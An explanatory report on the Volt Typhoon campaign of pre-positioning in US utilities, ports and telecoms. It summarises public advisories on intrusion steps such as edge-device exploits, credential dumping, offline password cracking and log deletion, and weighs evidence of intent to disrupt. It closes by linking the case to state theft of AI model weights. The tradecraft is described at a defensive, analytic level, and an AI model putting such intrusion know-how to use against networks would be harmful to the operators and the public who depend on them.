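# Volt Typhoon and pre-positioning in infrastructure for use in a future crisis

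## What pre-positioning is and how Volt Typhoon became known

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group of hackers who, according to the United States and its closest intelligence partners, work for the Chinese state. The Chinese government denies involvement. On 7 February 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency and the FBI announced that the group had broken into the networks of organisations that provide Americans' communications, energy, transport and water. They published their findings in a CISA advisory called *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, whose co-signers included the US Department of Energy, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and New Zealand.

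Chinese state hackers had been breaking into American networks for many years, mostly to copy commercial designs and government files. But in the February announcement, the agencies judged this group's targets and behaviour to be "not consistent with traditional cyber espionage" and assessed with high confidence that it was preparing to disrupt physical services in a major crisis or conflict with the United States. In a notice that TSA carried the same day, officials described a strategic shift in Chinese activity from spying to preparing disruptive attacks, which could endanger Americans' physical safety and delay the US military. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, said that the intrusions found so far were "likely the tip of the iceberg".

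### Pre-positioning, espionage and attack

Pre-positioning means gaining and keeping access to a network in peacetime so that one can disrupt it later, on order. Held access is the working entry that an intruder keeps in the meantime but does not yet use for its final purpose. Examples include a stolen administrator's password that still opens a utility's remote-login system and a hidden program that waits for instructions.

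Pre-positioned access yields little until somebody gives the order to use it, and it is useful then only if it still works. Espionage is useful whenever the intruder collects information. Salt Typhoon, a separate Chinese group with a similar name, broke into American telecommunications companies and benefited every day that it obtained calls and messages. An attack takes effect immediately, as when criminals locked the computers of the Colonial Pipeline company in 2021 and fuel stopped flowing. Martin's *Typhoons in Cyberspace*, a 2025 commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, describes Salt Typhoon as a strategic spying operation and Volt Typhoon as military preparation for a confrontation, most probably over Taiwan. It adds that China had not yet activated any of Volt Typhoon's access.

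According to The Strategist's *Recent Chinese cyber intrusions signal a strategic shift*, an operation meant to produce a specific effect usually needs implants and long-term access well in advance. Intruders have to find a way in, learn how the network fits together and locate the machines that matter, which can take months. A government that started only once a crisis broke out would probably be too late.

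Espionage and pre-positioning are hard to tell apart from inside a breached network, because both kinds of intruder start by stealing passwords, mapping the network and trying to stay unnoticed. Microsoft (2023), in the first public account of the group, described an actor that "typically focuses on espionage" but also assessed, with only moderate confidence, that it was building the ability to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026), an entry in the European Repository of Cyber Incidents, still classifies the case as data theft and hijacking. A government may also later use access it first wanted for spying to carry out sabotage.

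Descriptions of what the group left behind also vary. Martin wrote of implants and "digital booby traps". *The Cyber Gap*, a September 2026 Council on Foreign Relations report by Ferren, Segal and Doshi, describes pre-positioned malware alongside dormant access. In their technical accounts, however, Microsoft found that the group rarely used malware once inside, and CISA found that it relied mainly on valid passwords to keep its access. Comparing what it left behind to planted bombs is therefore somewhat misleading. In most of the documented cases, the group had kept a way to log in, and someone would still have to use it to do the damage.

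Intruders can lose access when staff reset passwords, replace old equipment or discover them, so they have to maintain it. Volt Typhoon returned to the same organisations over several years to copy fresh credentials. The probability that an intruder's access still works in the next period is its survival chance. This needs separate values for access the intruder used during the period and access left alone, because each use creates a new opportunity for detection.

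A related measure is dwell time, the time between an intruder's entry and its discovery. It was ten months at a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, according to TechFinitive's *The power grid attackers*. CISA saw signs of footholds at least five years old at some other victims. These figures come only from discovered intrusions, so they are weak evidence of how long undiscovered ones last.

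### Office computers and pumps

A water company runs two kinds of computer system. Its IT network consists of the computers, servers and accounts used for office work such as email, billing and file sharing. Its operational technology (OT) consists of the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and electrical switches. Companies try to keep the two apart but seldom separate them completely, because engineers want to read measurements from their desks and repair control systems remotely.

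CISA's advisory describes how intruders moved through an unnamed water utility's network toward its operational technology (OT), the systems that control physical equipment. They connected through the utility's virtual private network (VPN), which lets employees work remotely, using an administrator's stolen credentials. Over nine months they moved to a file server, then to the domain controller, which checks every login and stores passwords in scrambled form, and then to two management servers. The second management server was next to the OT systems. The intruders used it to open PuTTY, a common program for logging in to other machines, and listed the connections that staff had saved. These potentially gave them a route to water treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation.

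The qualifier "potentially" is the agencies' own. A saved connection shows where a control computer is and how staff reach it. An intruder who wanted to stop the water would still have to log in, work out which equipment the computer controls, find commands that do real harm, and keep the operators from reversing them or switching to manual control. The agencies said that the group was positioning itself on IT networks to move towards OT, and they confirmed only one case in which it had moved into a control system.

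Access to the IT network alone can still cause serious trouble. Martin pointed to the British Library, where criminals crippled basic functions for months with a single ransomware attack. He asked readers to imagine dozens or hundreds of such attacks at once, with no ransom to pay because the aim would be political. These attacks would cause a different kind of harm from cutting off the water supply, and would require fewer steps.

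### How the group gets in and stays unseen

Living off the land means using tools and accounts already on a network instead of bringing in malware. Volt Typhoon's operators use the administration programs that come with Windows and sign in with real employees' passwords. Security software that looks for foreign programs finds none, so defenders have to notice that a legitimate account is behaving oddly.

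A zero-day is a software flaw that someone exploits before the software's maker has a fix for it. Because defenders have no update to install, a zero-day in a firewall or VPN device gives attackers a way into even a well-maintained network. Volt Typhoon has used several zero-days, but CISA found that it also often relied on published attack code for known flaws, which works against organisations that have been slow to update.

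A relay network is a chain of hijacked routers and other devices that hides where an intruder is connecting from. The victim might see a connection from a home router in its own country, and tracing it back leads to the router's unsuspecting owner. *KV-botnet*, a study by the US internet carrier Lumen Technologies, describes a relay network that Volt Typhoon shared with other Chinese state-sponsored groups.

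### Names and dates

Security companies each choose their own names for the hacking groups they track, so one group can have many names. Volt Typhoon is also called Vanguard Panda, Bronze Silhouette, Redfly, Insidious Taurus, UNC3236 and Voltzite, and Microsoft previously called it Dev-0391 and Storm-0391. The February 2024 advisory attributes the group to the Chinese state without naming an organisation within it, but Martin identifies the group as the cyber unit of the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces.

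The public record runs as follows:

- Early 2019 or before: the oldest footholds, counting back five years from CISA's statement of February 2024.
- Mid-2021: the start of the activity that Microsoft later described. Its researchers found the first traces that year while investigating an attack on the port of Houston, according to Tom's Hardware.
- 24 May 2023: Microsoft makes the group public. On the same day, as Lostri (2023) reported, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issue a first joint advisory.
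- December 2023: Lumen describes the KV-botnet. In January 2024 the US government announces that it has disrupted the network.
- 7 February 2024: CISA and its partners publish the advisory on pre-positioning.
- April 2025: the *Wall Street Journal* reports on a closed meeting in 2024 at which, in the view of US participants, Chinese officials tacitly admitted the intrusions.
- November 2025: Mike Burgess, head of Australia's domestic intelligence service, says that Chinese hackers have probed Australian infrastructure as well.
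- 23 April 2026: CISA and agencies in other countries, Germany and Japan among them, warn about relay networks that Volt Typhoon and other groups use, as covered in Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026).
- 28 October 2026: Lumen's researchers disclose "Silent Train", a system of short-lived relay chains in use since late 2023, and say that they have notified hundreds of victims, according to Kapko (2026), in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network*. Sources tell DiMolfetta (2026), in *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, that the operation also affected Energy Department facilities and utilities.

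### Why Guam and Taiwan recur

Microsoft's first report singled out Guam, a US island territory in the western Pacific with about 170,000 inhabitants. Guam is more than 3,300 nautical miles west of Hawaii and closer to Beijing than to Hawaii. The US military owns about a quarter of the land. *Guam* (Tilghman, 2023), a briefing for the US Congress, reports some 6,400 active-duty personnel there, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Guam’s Strategic Importance in the Indo-Pacific* gives a later figure of about 9,700 uniformed personnel. The island's airfields, fuel stores and submarine base would support American forces in a war anywhere in the region.

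Planners think most about a war over Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims. If China attacked, the United States might defend Taiwan, and its forces would have to cross an ocean to do so. The United States has far more troops in Japan and South Korea than on Guam, but Tilghman noted doubts about whether those governments would cooperate fully in operations over Taiwan. Washington needs no other government's permission to operate from Guam. China therefore has a reason to stop US operations there, or at least slow them. Tilghman had a military strike in mind, but a failure of power, water or communications could have the same effect.

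The bases also depend on civilian suppliers. Guam's civilian power utility sells about 20% of its energy to the US Navy, according to Tom's Hardware, so an intruder in the utility's network might be able to disrupt a naval base. Intruders in mainland ports, railways and telephone companies might similarly be able to disrupt the movement of troops and equipment west in the first weeks of a war.

Guam's location makes a plan for wartime disruption plausible, but it does not by itself rule out espionage. Guam would interest a spy as much as a saboteur, because ship movements, fuel deliveries and military communications are worth knowing about in peacetime.

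### The two questions

The first question is what the access was for, and the agencies have answered it confidently. The evidence for their answer comes from breached organisations, official assessments, measurements of network traffic, Chinese statements and military writings, and earlier cases in which a state used access it had held.

The second is what we can learn from this record about a state that waits for the right moment to steal from an AI developer. Such a state would want the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, because anyone who copies them can run the model. If it already had access to the developer's systems, it could copy the current model at once and risk being discovered and shut out, or it could stay hidden until the developer had trained a more important model and risk losing access first. Volt Typhoon is the best-documented case of a state apparently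 choosing to wait, although it was waiting to disrupt infrastructure, not to steal.

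## What the intruders did inside utilities, ports and telecommunications companies

The most detailed evidence about Volt Typhoon comes from the networks it broke into. CISA, the NSA and the FBI helped breached organisations investigate, and based their February 2024 advisory on what they found. The group adapted to each victim but typically took the same steps in the same order. Most of those steps would suit either espionage or sabotage, so judging the group's purpose depends on which files it copied and what it did once it had access to almost all of a network.

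### The usual order of an intrusion

Before breaking into a network, Volt Typhoon's operators searched the web, including the target's own site, for information about how the network was built, what protected it and who ran it. Security companies reported that the operators also used search engines that list devices connected to the internet, which can reveal, for example, that a water company runs a certain model of firewall. Knowing the staff's habits helped the operators pass as staff later. At some victims they may have used stolen passwords only during working hours, because a login in the middle of the night can set off an alert.

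The intruders then broke in through a device that faces the internet, such as a router, a firewall or a VPN appliance. These devices have to accept connections from outside, so any attacker can try to exploit a flaw in one of them. In one case the intruders probably got in through a Fortinet firewall that its owner had not updated. Once inside, they usually switched to the victim's own VPN, which made their connections look like those of an employee working from home.

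An ordinary employee's account gives access to only a few machines, so the operators next sought an administrator's account. Sometimes they exploited a second flaw to raise their privileges, and sometimes they found a password left on the device they had just broken into. One unpatched Fortinet device held the account of a domain administrator, who has authority over every computer in an organisation's Windows network.

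With an administrator's account, they could open a remote session on the domain controller and copy its account database, which lists every user with their groups and scrambled password. The scrambling can't be reversed directly, but an intruder with a copy can guess passwords on their own computer, scramble each guess the same way and look for a match. The victim sees no failed logins. CISA thinks the group probably cracked passwords this way. It advises any organisation that finds Volt Typhoon on its network to assume that the intruders have compromised every account.

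The operators also studied the people who might remove them from the network. They extracted records of successful logins, which show who normally signs in to which machine and when. At one victim, they took a network administrator's browsing history, then returned about four months later for the passwords saved in the same browser and the key that protects them. According to CISA, they used administrators' browser data to find personal email addresses, perhaps to learn of planned network changes that could lock them out. They selectively deleted logs to hide their activity.

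Once the group had working accounts, CISA observed minimal activity apart from further looking around. Security companies also told the agencies that the intruders became inactive after stealing passwords and did not export data. A team sent to steal documents would normally be busiest at this point.

The intruders tended to steal passwords and leave everything else alone, but there were exceptions. They exported some files, as CISA reported in the same advisory, and at one victim they installed two copies of a program that opens a hidden channel from inside the network to the outside. They may also have done more than the records show, because an operator who signs in with a real employee's password and deletes logs leaves few traces.

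### Returning for fresh passwords

Volt Typhoon had to keep collecting passwords because staff change their passwords, leave and join. At one victim, the group probably copied the account database from three domain controllers over four years. At another, it copied the database twice in nine months, and at a third, a security company saw it collecting passwords at regular intervals. An organisation's domain controllers usually hold copies of the same database, so an intruder who copies it again gains little except newer passwords.

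The hackers gained access at a regional airport and returned every six months to check that they could still get in, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in January 2025 in an investigation that To Vima republished as *How Chinese Hackers Graduated From Clumsy Corporate Thieves to Military Weapons*.

The group evidently thought the access was worth the risk of these visits, even though it was taking almost nothing. But the visits don't show why it kept the access, because a spy who expected to need a network again would also keep the passwords current.

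Intruders who rely on passwords can also lose access easily, because a victim who resets all of them at once shuts out anyone without another way in. CISA tells victims to start by disconnecting the office network from the internet and then resetting every account, privileged or not. Few organisations would go to that trouble without a specific warning.

The longest duration in the public record is CISA's figure of five years, but the agency did not identify those victims or say how many there were. Indications of a foothold also don't prove continuous access, since someone who got in during 2019 may have lost access and regained it several times by 2024. The *Journal* likewise put the start of the campaign in 2019 or earlier.

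### How close they came to the equipment

The intruders at the unnamed water utility took nine months to reach a server next to the OT, and copied material from the file server along the way. The server next to the OT manages virtual machines, the software computers on which many organisations run their systems, and CISA judged that the intruders had probably chosen it for its position. They listed the connections saved on it, including some to network security devices, which an intruder might reconfigure to remove barriers between the office and plant networks.

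At one victim, the intruders packaged files about operational technology (OT) and probably sent them out. The files included diagrams and documentation of switchgear, the relays that cut off power when they detect a fault, and the supervisory systems operators use to monitor and control a plant. Elsewhere, the intruders browsed folders of construction drawings. Somebody planning to damage a plant would need such documents, though an engineering company might also want them for commercial reasons.

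The operators also tried manufacturers' default passwords on operational technology (OT) machines that belonged to the same Windows network as the office computers. In some cases the stolen account database alone would have let them into OT, because the equipment accepted the same logins. According to CISA, an intruder with that access could, for example, switch off the cooling in a server room or disrupt energy and water controls. At some facilities the group could have reached the security cameras.

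The advisory describes only one compromise in which the intruders went further and moved into a control system. They were also in a position to move into a second, but the agencies did not say what either system controlled. Two months earlier, US officials had told the *Washington Post* that none of the intrusions had affected the industrial control systems that run pumps and other critical functions. The two statements are compatible if "affected" means "interfered with". Investigators may also have learned of the case between the two statements.

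Dragos, a US company that sells security products for industrial systems, tracks a group it calls Voltzite, which shares technical features with Volt Typhoon. In February 2026 Dragos reported that Voltzite had broken into cellular gateways, which connect remote equipment over the mobile network, and used them to reach the operations of US oil and gas pipelines. According to Dragos, the group then moved to the workstations on which engineers configure the equipment, copied configuration files and alarm data, and looked into which operating conditions would trigger a shutdown.

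If Dragos is right, this case comes closer to attack planning than any other published case, because knowing the conditions that cause a shutdown has little value for ordinary spying. However, the evidence comes from a single vendor with products to sell, and an overlap between two groups does not prove they are the same people.

### Littleton, Massachusetts

Almost every account of a breached utility does not name it. Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments is the exception, largely because its general manager, Nick Lawler, decided to talk publicly. It was the only hacked utility that would speak to the television programme *60 Minutes*, according to CBS News' *China's capacity to hack the U.S. is growing*.

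Littleton has about 10,000 residents and lies 30 miles northwest of Boston. Its utility runs no power plants, is not part of the high-voltage bulk electric system and is not a major supplier to any military base. Lawler told the American Public Power Association, the trade body for community-owned utilities, that he could not see why the federal government would treat the utility as a priority. Eric Goldstein, then a senior CISA official, told the *Post* that with small victims in general, the group may have taken whatever access it could get, hoping to move later to larger customers in the same supply chain.

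The utility learned of the intrusion on a Friday afternoon in November 2023, the week before Thanksgiving. A caller who said he was from the FBI told Lawler that Littleton was one of about 200 critical infrastructure organisations that Volt Typhoon had hacked, and asked him to click on a link sent to his personal email. Lawler suspected a scam and rang the local FBI office himself. He was still not convinced when, on Monday morning, agents from the FBI and CISA arrived at his office. (In The Record's *Volt Typhoon hackers were in Massachusetts utility’s systems for 10 months*, it is the assistant general manager who takes the call.)

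The utility was already installing Dragos's sensors on its OT under a programme supported by the Department of Energy. Lawler said they had been in place for a month or two. The sensors now helped the utility see where the intruders were going, though they had not led it to discover them. Dragos identified movement between machines close to the OT, through file sharing and remote desktop sessions. Lawler said the activity logs made the breach real to him.

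With Lawler's permission, the investigators left the intruders in the network for about another month to watch how the group worked. The network stayed open to attack during that time. Littleton then rebuilt it from scratch with CISA's help and isolated its key parts from one another.

SecurityWeek's *China’s Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days* reports that Dragos dated the entry to February 2023 and put the intruders' stay at more than 300 days. The discovery on Friday 17 November came at most 289 days after the entry, so the total appears to include part of the month in which investigators were watching. The intruders had probably been inside for between eight and a half and nine and a half months before they were discovered.

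Dragos said that the hackers collected data on OT systems and particularly sought operating procedures and the physical layout of the grid. Such data would help an attacker decide where to strike. The intruders did not obtain sensitive customer information. Dragos told SecurityWeek that in many other cases the group exported geographic data on energy systems.

Accounts differ on how the intruders got in. In Boston 25 News' *Targeting American Utilities*, Lawler spoke of a zero-day in the firewall. But he told the power association that an outside security provider had failed to finish installing a firewall update, and MITRE's *Dark Reading*, a summary of press coverage, describes the flaw as a year old. A flaw stops being a zero-day once the vendor issues a fix, so Lawler may have been describing how the flaw was first discovered. The unfinished update is the better-supported explanation,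 and it reflects worse on the utility and its contractor.

Sources also disagree about what protected the equipment. According to MITRE, the utility had divided its network into separate segments, which kept the attackers out of the OT network. But Lawler called the network flat, meaning that anyone with an administrator's password could reach all of it, and Dragos listed the mixing of IT and OT traffic among the utility's problems. Miller (2025), however, told a US congressional commission in *Patrick Miller Testimony* that the group had infiltrated the OT systems themselves.

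Lawler and Dragos worked on the network and had little reason to make it sound worse than it was, so their description of weak separation is probably accurate. Some barrier may still have protected the most important machines. CBS News reported that investigators caught the hackers before they had operational control, and neither Lawler nor Dragos described the hackers sending a command to any equipment. It is much less certain that segmentation stopped them, because they may have had a route to the OT and not taken it.

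Most of the technical detail comes from Dragos, which published it in a case study promoting its sensors and monitoring service. Dragos said it had to withhold much because of ongoing law enforcement operations. Lawler's interviews confirm the main events but not the technical findings.

### Ports, pipelines and other named targets

The Port of Houston caught its intruders almost immediately. On 19 August 2021, someone posing as an engineer from one of the port's software suppliers entered a server that let employees reset their passwords from home. According to To Vima, the hackers gained a foothold in 31 seconds and downloaded all the staff's passwords in encrypted form before the port disconnected the server. They used a zero-day vulnerability in the password software. Until shortly before the intrusion, the port had relied on basic antivirus software and a single IT employee who worked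 part-time on security.

A month later the port announced that it had defended itself and that the attack had affected no operational data or systems (KTRK, *Port of Houston targeted by hackers believed to be with foreign government*, 2021). The cranes and cargo systems were indeed unaffected, but the hackers had taken the password file. Microsoft's analysts then found the same group using the same flaw against consulting and IT companies, which helped them recognise the group as a new actor.

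In 2022 and 2023, FBI agents visited more than a dozen breached sites. They found that security was generally mediocre and that some victims did not know they had been breached. The hackers were usually not installing malware or stealing trade secrets. Journalists have published a few details about individual targets, mostly from anonymous sources.

| Target | What the press reported | Reported by |
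|---|---|---|
| Water utility in Hawaii | Breached | Sun Journal |
| Major West Coast port | Breached | Sun Journal |
| At least one oil and gas pipeline | Breached, with no effect on control systems | Sun Journal |
| Texas grid operator and utility regulator | Attempted connections in August 2023, with no evidence of success | Sun Journal |
| Utility in Los Angeles | Intruders searched for its plans for responding to an emergency | To Vima |
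| Small air traffic control facility on the West Coast | Targeted | To Vima |

The Los Angeles search is the most telling of these details because emergency plans have little commercial value but would show an attacker how quickly the utility could recover and what it would do first.

Some longer lists of victims may include intrusions by other Chinese hackers. CBS News named New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority and 13 gas pipeline operators among the places that China is believed to have targeted over the years, but it did not attribute those intrusions to Volt Typhoon. Chinese hackers were already stealing data about pipeline control systems in 2012.

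### Guam and the telecommunications companies

Microsoft found that the group had breached a communications provider on Guam. A National Guard article from July 2023 refers to malicious code in the island's telecommunications systems, although Microsoft stressed that the group rarely used malware. Neither source identifies the company.

Docomo Pacific, a Guam carrier named in reports and a subsidiary of Japan's NTT Docomo, was hacked, but Volt Typhoon's responsibility is unproven. *U.S. uncovers hacking campaign targeting Guam's critical infrastructure*, a Tom's Hardware summary of a Bloomberg investigation, lists the company among well-known victims still recovering from breaches. But the Pacific Island Times reported that it was unclear whether Volt Typhoon had any part in the cyberattack that caused an internet outage at Docomo Pacific in March 2023, or in another on Guam's public hospital.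 Causing an outage would also be out of character for a group that tries to stay unnoticed.

It is also uncertain whether the Guam Power Authority was breached. Federal agents began visiting its head of cybersecurity, Melvyn Kwek, in 2022. They first asked him to look at his network and then asked to look at it themselves, according to Bloomberg Law's *The US’s Worst Fears of Chinese Hacking Are on Display in Guam* (2025). This meant analysing traffic for small anomalies, often for months. After the article appeared, the authority answered questions from a local broadcaster. In the answers reported in KUAM's *GPA releases FAQ on cybersecurity efforts following high-profile article*, it described a security programme dating from 2015 and an independent fibre-optic network, but neither confirmed nor denied a breach.

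The most prominent reported victim outside the United States is Singtel, Singapore's largest mobile carrier, which detected malware in June 2024. Insurance Journal's *Chinese Group Accused of Hacking Singtel in Telecom Attacks* (2024) cites two people familiar with the investigation who said investigators blamed Volt Typhoon. Singtel had noticed suspicious traffic in a core router and found malware there in a "listening" mode, apparently never activated. One of the two people said this strengthened a suspicion that the hackers were either testing a new capability or creating an entry point for later attacks. Singtel confirmed that it had found malware but said it had lost no data and could not tell whether this was the same incident the two people described.

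In August 2024, Lumen's researchers linked Volt Typhoon, with moderate confidence, to a web shell, a small program that gives an intruder remote control of the server it is planted on. This one captured customers' login details, so the hackers could enter the customers' own networks as legitimate users. They breached four US companies, including internet service providers, and one in India. An intruder can therefore use a telecommunications company to reach other organisations without intercepting any calls. Salt Typhoon, a different group, carried out the better-known breaches of AT&T and Verizon.

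In the telecommunications cases, unlike those at the utilities, the hackers planted malware. It is not clear from the public evidence whether the group works differently inside telecommunications companies or investigators have attributed some other group's work to it.

### Limits of the case reports

People outside a victim's network often discovered the intrusion. Goldstein told the *Post* that technology companies usually notice communications with a server the hacker is using, rather than seeing the hacker inside a customer's network. When a software or communications company alerts CISA to a victim, the agency may need a court order to learn the victim's name. This kind of detection relies on servers that investigators already recognise, so it would miss an intruder who used a new server, and perhaps also one who had not connected for a year.

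No one has a reliable count of the victims. The FBI told Lawler in November 2023 that there were about 200, but in December the *Post* reported about two dozen over the previous year. The smaller figure may cover only organisations that officials considered critical. US officials said in 2024 that any number was probably an underestimate. McLaughlin (2024) reported that March that little public data existed about the intrusions, and Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, told her that the search for them was not finished. In October 2026, Kapko reported that the group had infiltrated hundreds of critical infrastructure networks through its newer relay system.

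Most victims remain anonymous, so outsiders cannot check the agencies' descriptions or tell whether two reports concern the same organisation. The *Journal*'s water-treatment case, in which hackers spent at least nine months inside and moved to a neighbouring server, is very probably the water utility in CISA's advisory, so counting the two separately could make one event look like a pattern. Victims also have reasons to stay silent. Guam's rival telecommunications companies did not want to publicise their weaknesses and resisted working together during a congressional visit in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware. Guam's power authority declined monitoring by the security company Mandiant because it was concerned about outside oversight.

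Even a thorough investigation may not establish that the intruders have gone. Morgan Adamski of the NSA said that when an adversary lives off the land, using tools already on the network, it is especially hard to determine that a break-in has happened and to be confident afterwards that the intruder is out. Investigators have been unable to work out how the group entered some of the networks.

None of these reports records a disruption that Volt Typhoon caused. This would be expected whether the group was waiting for an order or collecting information for plans that China might never carry out. It also means that nobody outside China knows how well the access would work. In the autumn of 2023, the US national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told telecommunications and technology executives that Chinese hackers could shut down dozens of ports, power grids and other targets at will, according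 to people familiar with the meeting. The published cases show only that the hackers had administrators' passwords at many organisations, documents about the equipment at some, and access to a control system at one or a few.

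## How US and allied agencies inferred an intent to disrupt

US agencies inferred from Volt Typhoon's behaviour inside networks, and from intelligence they have kept secret, that the group is preparing to disrupt American infrastructure. The public evidence includes no Chinese order, plan or intercepted conversation, so outsiders can check only the reasoning about behaviour.

### The argument

In the February 2024 advisory, CISA and its partners relied on four observations:

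- The group chose targets that hold little a spy would want.
- It collected diagrams and documentation of operational technology (OT).
- It tried to get from office networks into OT.
- After stealing passwords it went quiet, apart from looking around and returning for newer passwords.

From this evidence, the agencies concluded with high confidence that the group was positioning itself on IT networks so that it could move into OT and disrupt it. They wrote only that they were concerned about the potential for China to go ahead, so accepting their finding doesn't require believing that China has decided to attack anything. In US intelligence writing, a confidence level describes the quality of the evidence behind a judgement, and a high-confidence judgement can still be wrong.

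An observation is evidence of an intent to disrupt only to the extent that it would be unlikely if the group had another purpose. The choice of targets is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. A small water company has few secrets, but spying could explain an intrusion into a telecommunications company, which carries millions of people's calls and messages. Easterly (2024) was more cautious than the advisory. In *The CCP Cyber Threat to the American Homeland and National Security*, her written testimony to a House committee, she said that "some" of the affected organisations were not targets for their intelligence value.

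The list of victims also depends on where investigators look. CISA's job is to protect critical infrastructure, and its monitoring programme, CyberSentry, covered nearly 30 organisations at the time, including major pipelines and a large airport. Microsoft, whose customers are more varied, had found the group targeting manufacturing, construction, education and government as well. If the group entered many organisations it had no reason to sabotage, its presence in water companies is weaker evidence that it intended to disrupt them.

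The diagrams are better evidence of an intent to disrupt, because few spies need to know how a substation's protective relays work. But the agencies gave only one detailed example to support their general statement that the group mainly collects information useful for physical attacks. The attempts to enter operational technology (OT) are even harder to explain as spying, since control systems hold no correspondence or commercial designs, but few cases have been confirmed.

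The intruders' inactivity after stealing the passwords is also hard to explain as ordinary spying, but the evidence for that inactivity comes from records they partly deleted. In *The Threat to Our Nation's Critical Infrastructure Posed by Cyberattacks*, Joyce (2024), who had retired as the NSA's director of cybersecurity, told Congress that the intruders "were not there to steal information", and that alarms designed to catch large volumes of outgoing data therefore do not detect them. Those alarms would also miss a small theft of documents.

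### From moderate to high confidence

Microsoft raised the possibility of disruption in May 2023, with moderate confidence, but also wrote that the behaviour it had observed suggested the group intended to spy and stay undetected for as long as possible. It thus saw espionage as the current activity and disruption as something the group might be working towards. Security Magazine's *Advisory warning issued for PRC state-sponsored cyber activity* reported that the joint advisory the Five Eyes agencies published that day shared technical details of the intruders' methods.

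Microsoft's earlier judgement concerned communications links across the Pacific. The "high confidence" judgement nine months later came from government agencies and concerned physical equipment in several sectors, so the change in confidence was not simply a rise in one estimate.

According to CISA, the change was that investigators now knew the activity was part of a broader campaign, with victims on the US mainland as well as in Guam and other territories. The agencies had also worked inside the networks of breached organisations. Joyce likewise said that American defenders came to understand the campaign in 2023. He said that foreign intelligence, combined with data from companies, had helped to uncover it, and that 11 large companies had signed the May 2023 advisory. Officials were therefore already using secret intelligence in May, so some of the change by February may have been in what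 they were willing to publish.

Officials also said that China had changed its strategy. Easterly wrote that CISA had become increasingly concerned about the shift over the previous two years. But Volt Typhoon had already been in some networks for at least five years by then, so China's behaviour probably changed well before American officials recognised the change.

### Where the allies differed

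The allied agencies co-signed the February advisory, but the US agencies made its high-confidence judgement. Canada's cyber centre assessed that the direct threat to Canadian infrastructure was probably lower than that to American infrastructure, but that Canada would probably suffer too if American systems failed, because the two countries' infrastructure is closely connected. The Australian and New Zealand agencies wrote only that their countries' infrastructure could be vulnerable to similar activity. The British agency offered no separate estimate in the advisory's summary.

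These differences concern each country's own exposure, and none of the allies disputed the American interpretation of what the group was doing in the United States. Canada's lower estimate would also be expected if the group aimed to hinder American forces in the Pacific, although the Canadians did not give their reasons.

In a later fact sheet for executives, CISA and its partners repeated Canada's warning about cross-border effects but left out its judgement that the direct threat to Canada was lower than to the United States. They also described Volt Typhoon as a critical business risk for every organisation in the United States and allied countries.

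### What the agency heads told Congress

On 31 January 2024, a week before the advisory, the heads of the FBI, the NSA and CISA testified to the House Select Committee on the CCP together with Harry Coker, the national cyber director. All four said that Chinese hackers were pre-positioning in American infrastructure, but they described the purpose differently (hearing transcript, *The CCP Cyber Threat to the American Homeland and National Security*, 2024).

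Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, was the most definite, saying that the hackers were preparing to cause real-world harm "if and when China decides the time has come to strike" and that attacks on civilians were part of China's plan. In his written statement, *The CCP Cyber Threats to the American Homeland and National Security*, Wray (2024) tied the preparation to a single scenario, an invasion of Taiwan, in which China would use the back doors to cripple vital systems and so limit American help to the island. Coker expected China to use the access early in a conflict to disrupt the US military's ability to mobilise.

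Easterly described two aims, hindering the military and causing panic among civilians. She recalled the fuel shortages after the Colonial Pipeline attack and asked the committee to imagine many pipelines, telephone networks, water systems and railways failing at once. For the second aim she cited Chinese military doctrine. The intrusions alone might not show which aim an intruder had, because someone who wanted to delay a troop train could leave the same traces in a railway's computers as someone who wanted to frighten commuters.

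General Paul Nakasone, the outgoing head of the NSA and US Cyber Command, gave the most restrained account. When a congressman asked why anyone would pre-position in oil and gas pipelines, he said it was an attempt to give China "options in crisis or conflict". His wording fits the public evidence best because he did not assume that China had decided to use the access.

The committee's leaders went further than most of the witnesses. Its chairman, Mike Gallagher, said the sole purpose of the intrusions was to be ready to destroy American infrastructure, and compared them to placing bombs on bridges. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, said they were meant to install malware that would do damage once activated. Easterly later told the committee that this was "actually not a malware issue", because the intruders were living off the land, using tools already on the systems. The malware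 Wray mentioned was on the routers in the group's relay network.

### The threat assessments of 2025 and 2026

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, publishes an annual report of their joint view of threats to the country. ODNI (2025) described Volt Typhoon as a campaign to gain access to critical infrastructure for attacks during a crisis or conflict. It wrote that Beijing "could consider" aggressive cyber operations against infrastructure and military assets if it believed a major conflict with Washington was imminent. Such attacks would aim to deter the United States by hampering its decisions, causing panic and interfering with the deployment of its forces.

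The phrase "could consider" is cautious because it leaves open that Chinese leaders might decide against an attack, even with a war approaching.

ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), published in March, kept the main judgement, describing both China and Russia as continuing their pre-positioning efforts for use against the United States. It also estimated that if the United States intervened in a conflict over Taiwan, it would probably face "significant but recoverable disruptions to its transportation sector" from Chinese cyber attacks.

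That is firmer than the 2025 wording about whether attacks would come, but it concerns a war that the United States has already joined, while the 2025 wording concerned one that Beijing expected. The disruption it describes is also much milder than the simultaneous failures that Easterly had asked Congress to imagine. The two accounts are compatible because she was describing a worst case and ODNI a probable one. ODNI did not explain how much of the disruption would depend on access that Volt Typhoon already held.

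In 2026 the intelligence agencies also judged that Chinese leaders had no current plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and no fixed timetable for unification. Wray had told the House committee in 2024 that the Communist Party had 2027 "circled on its calendar". If the 2026 judgement is right, China has no set date for using its access and would have to maintain it indefinitely.

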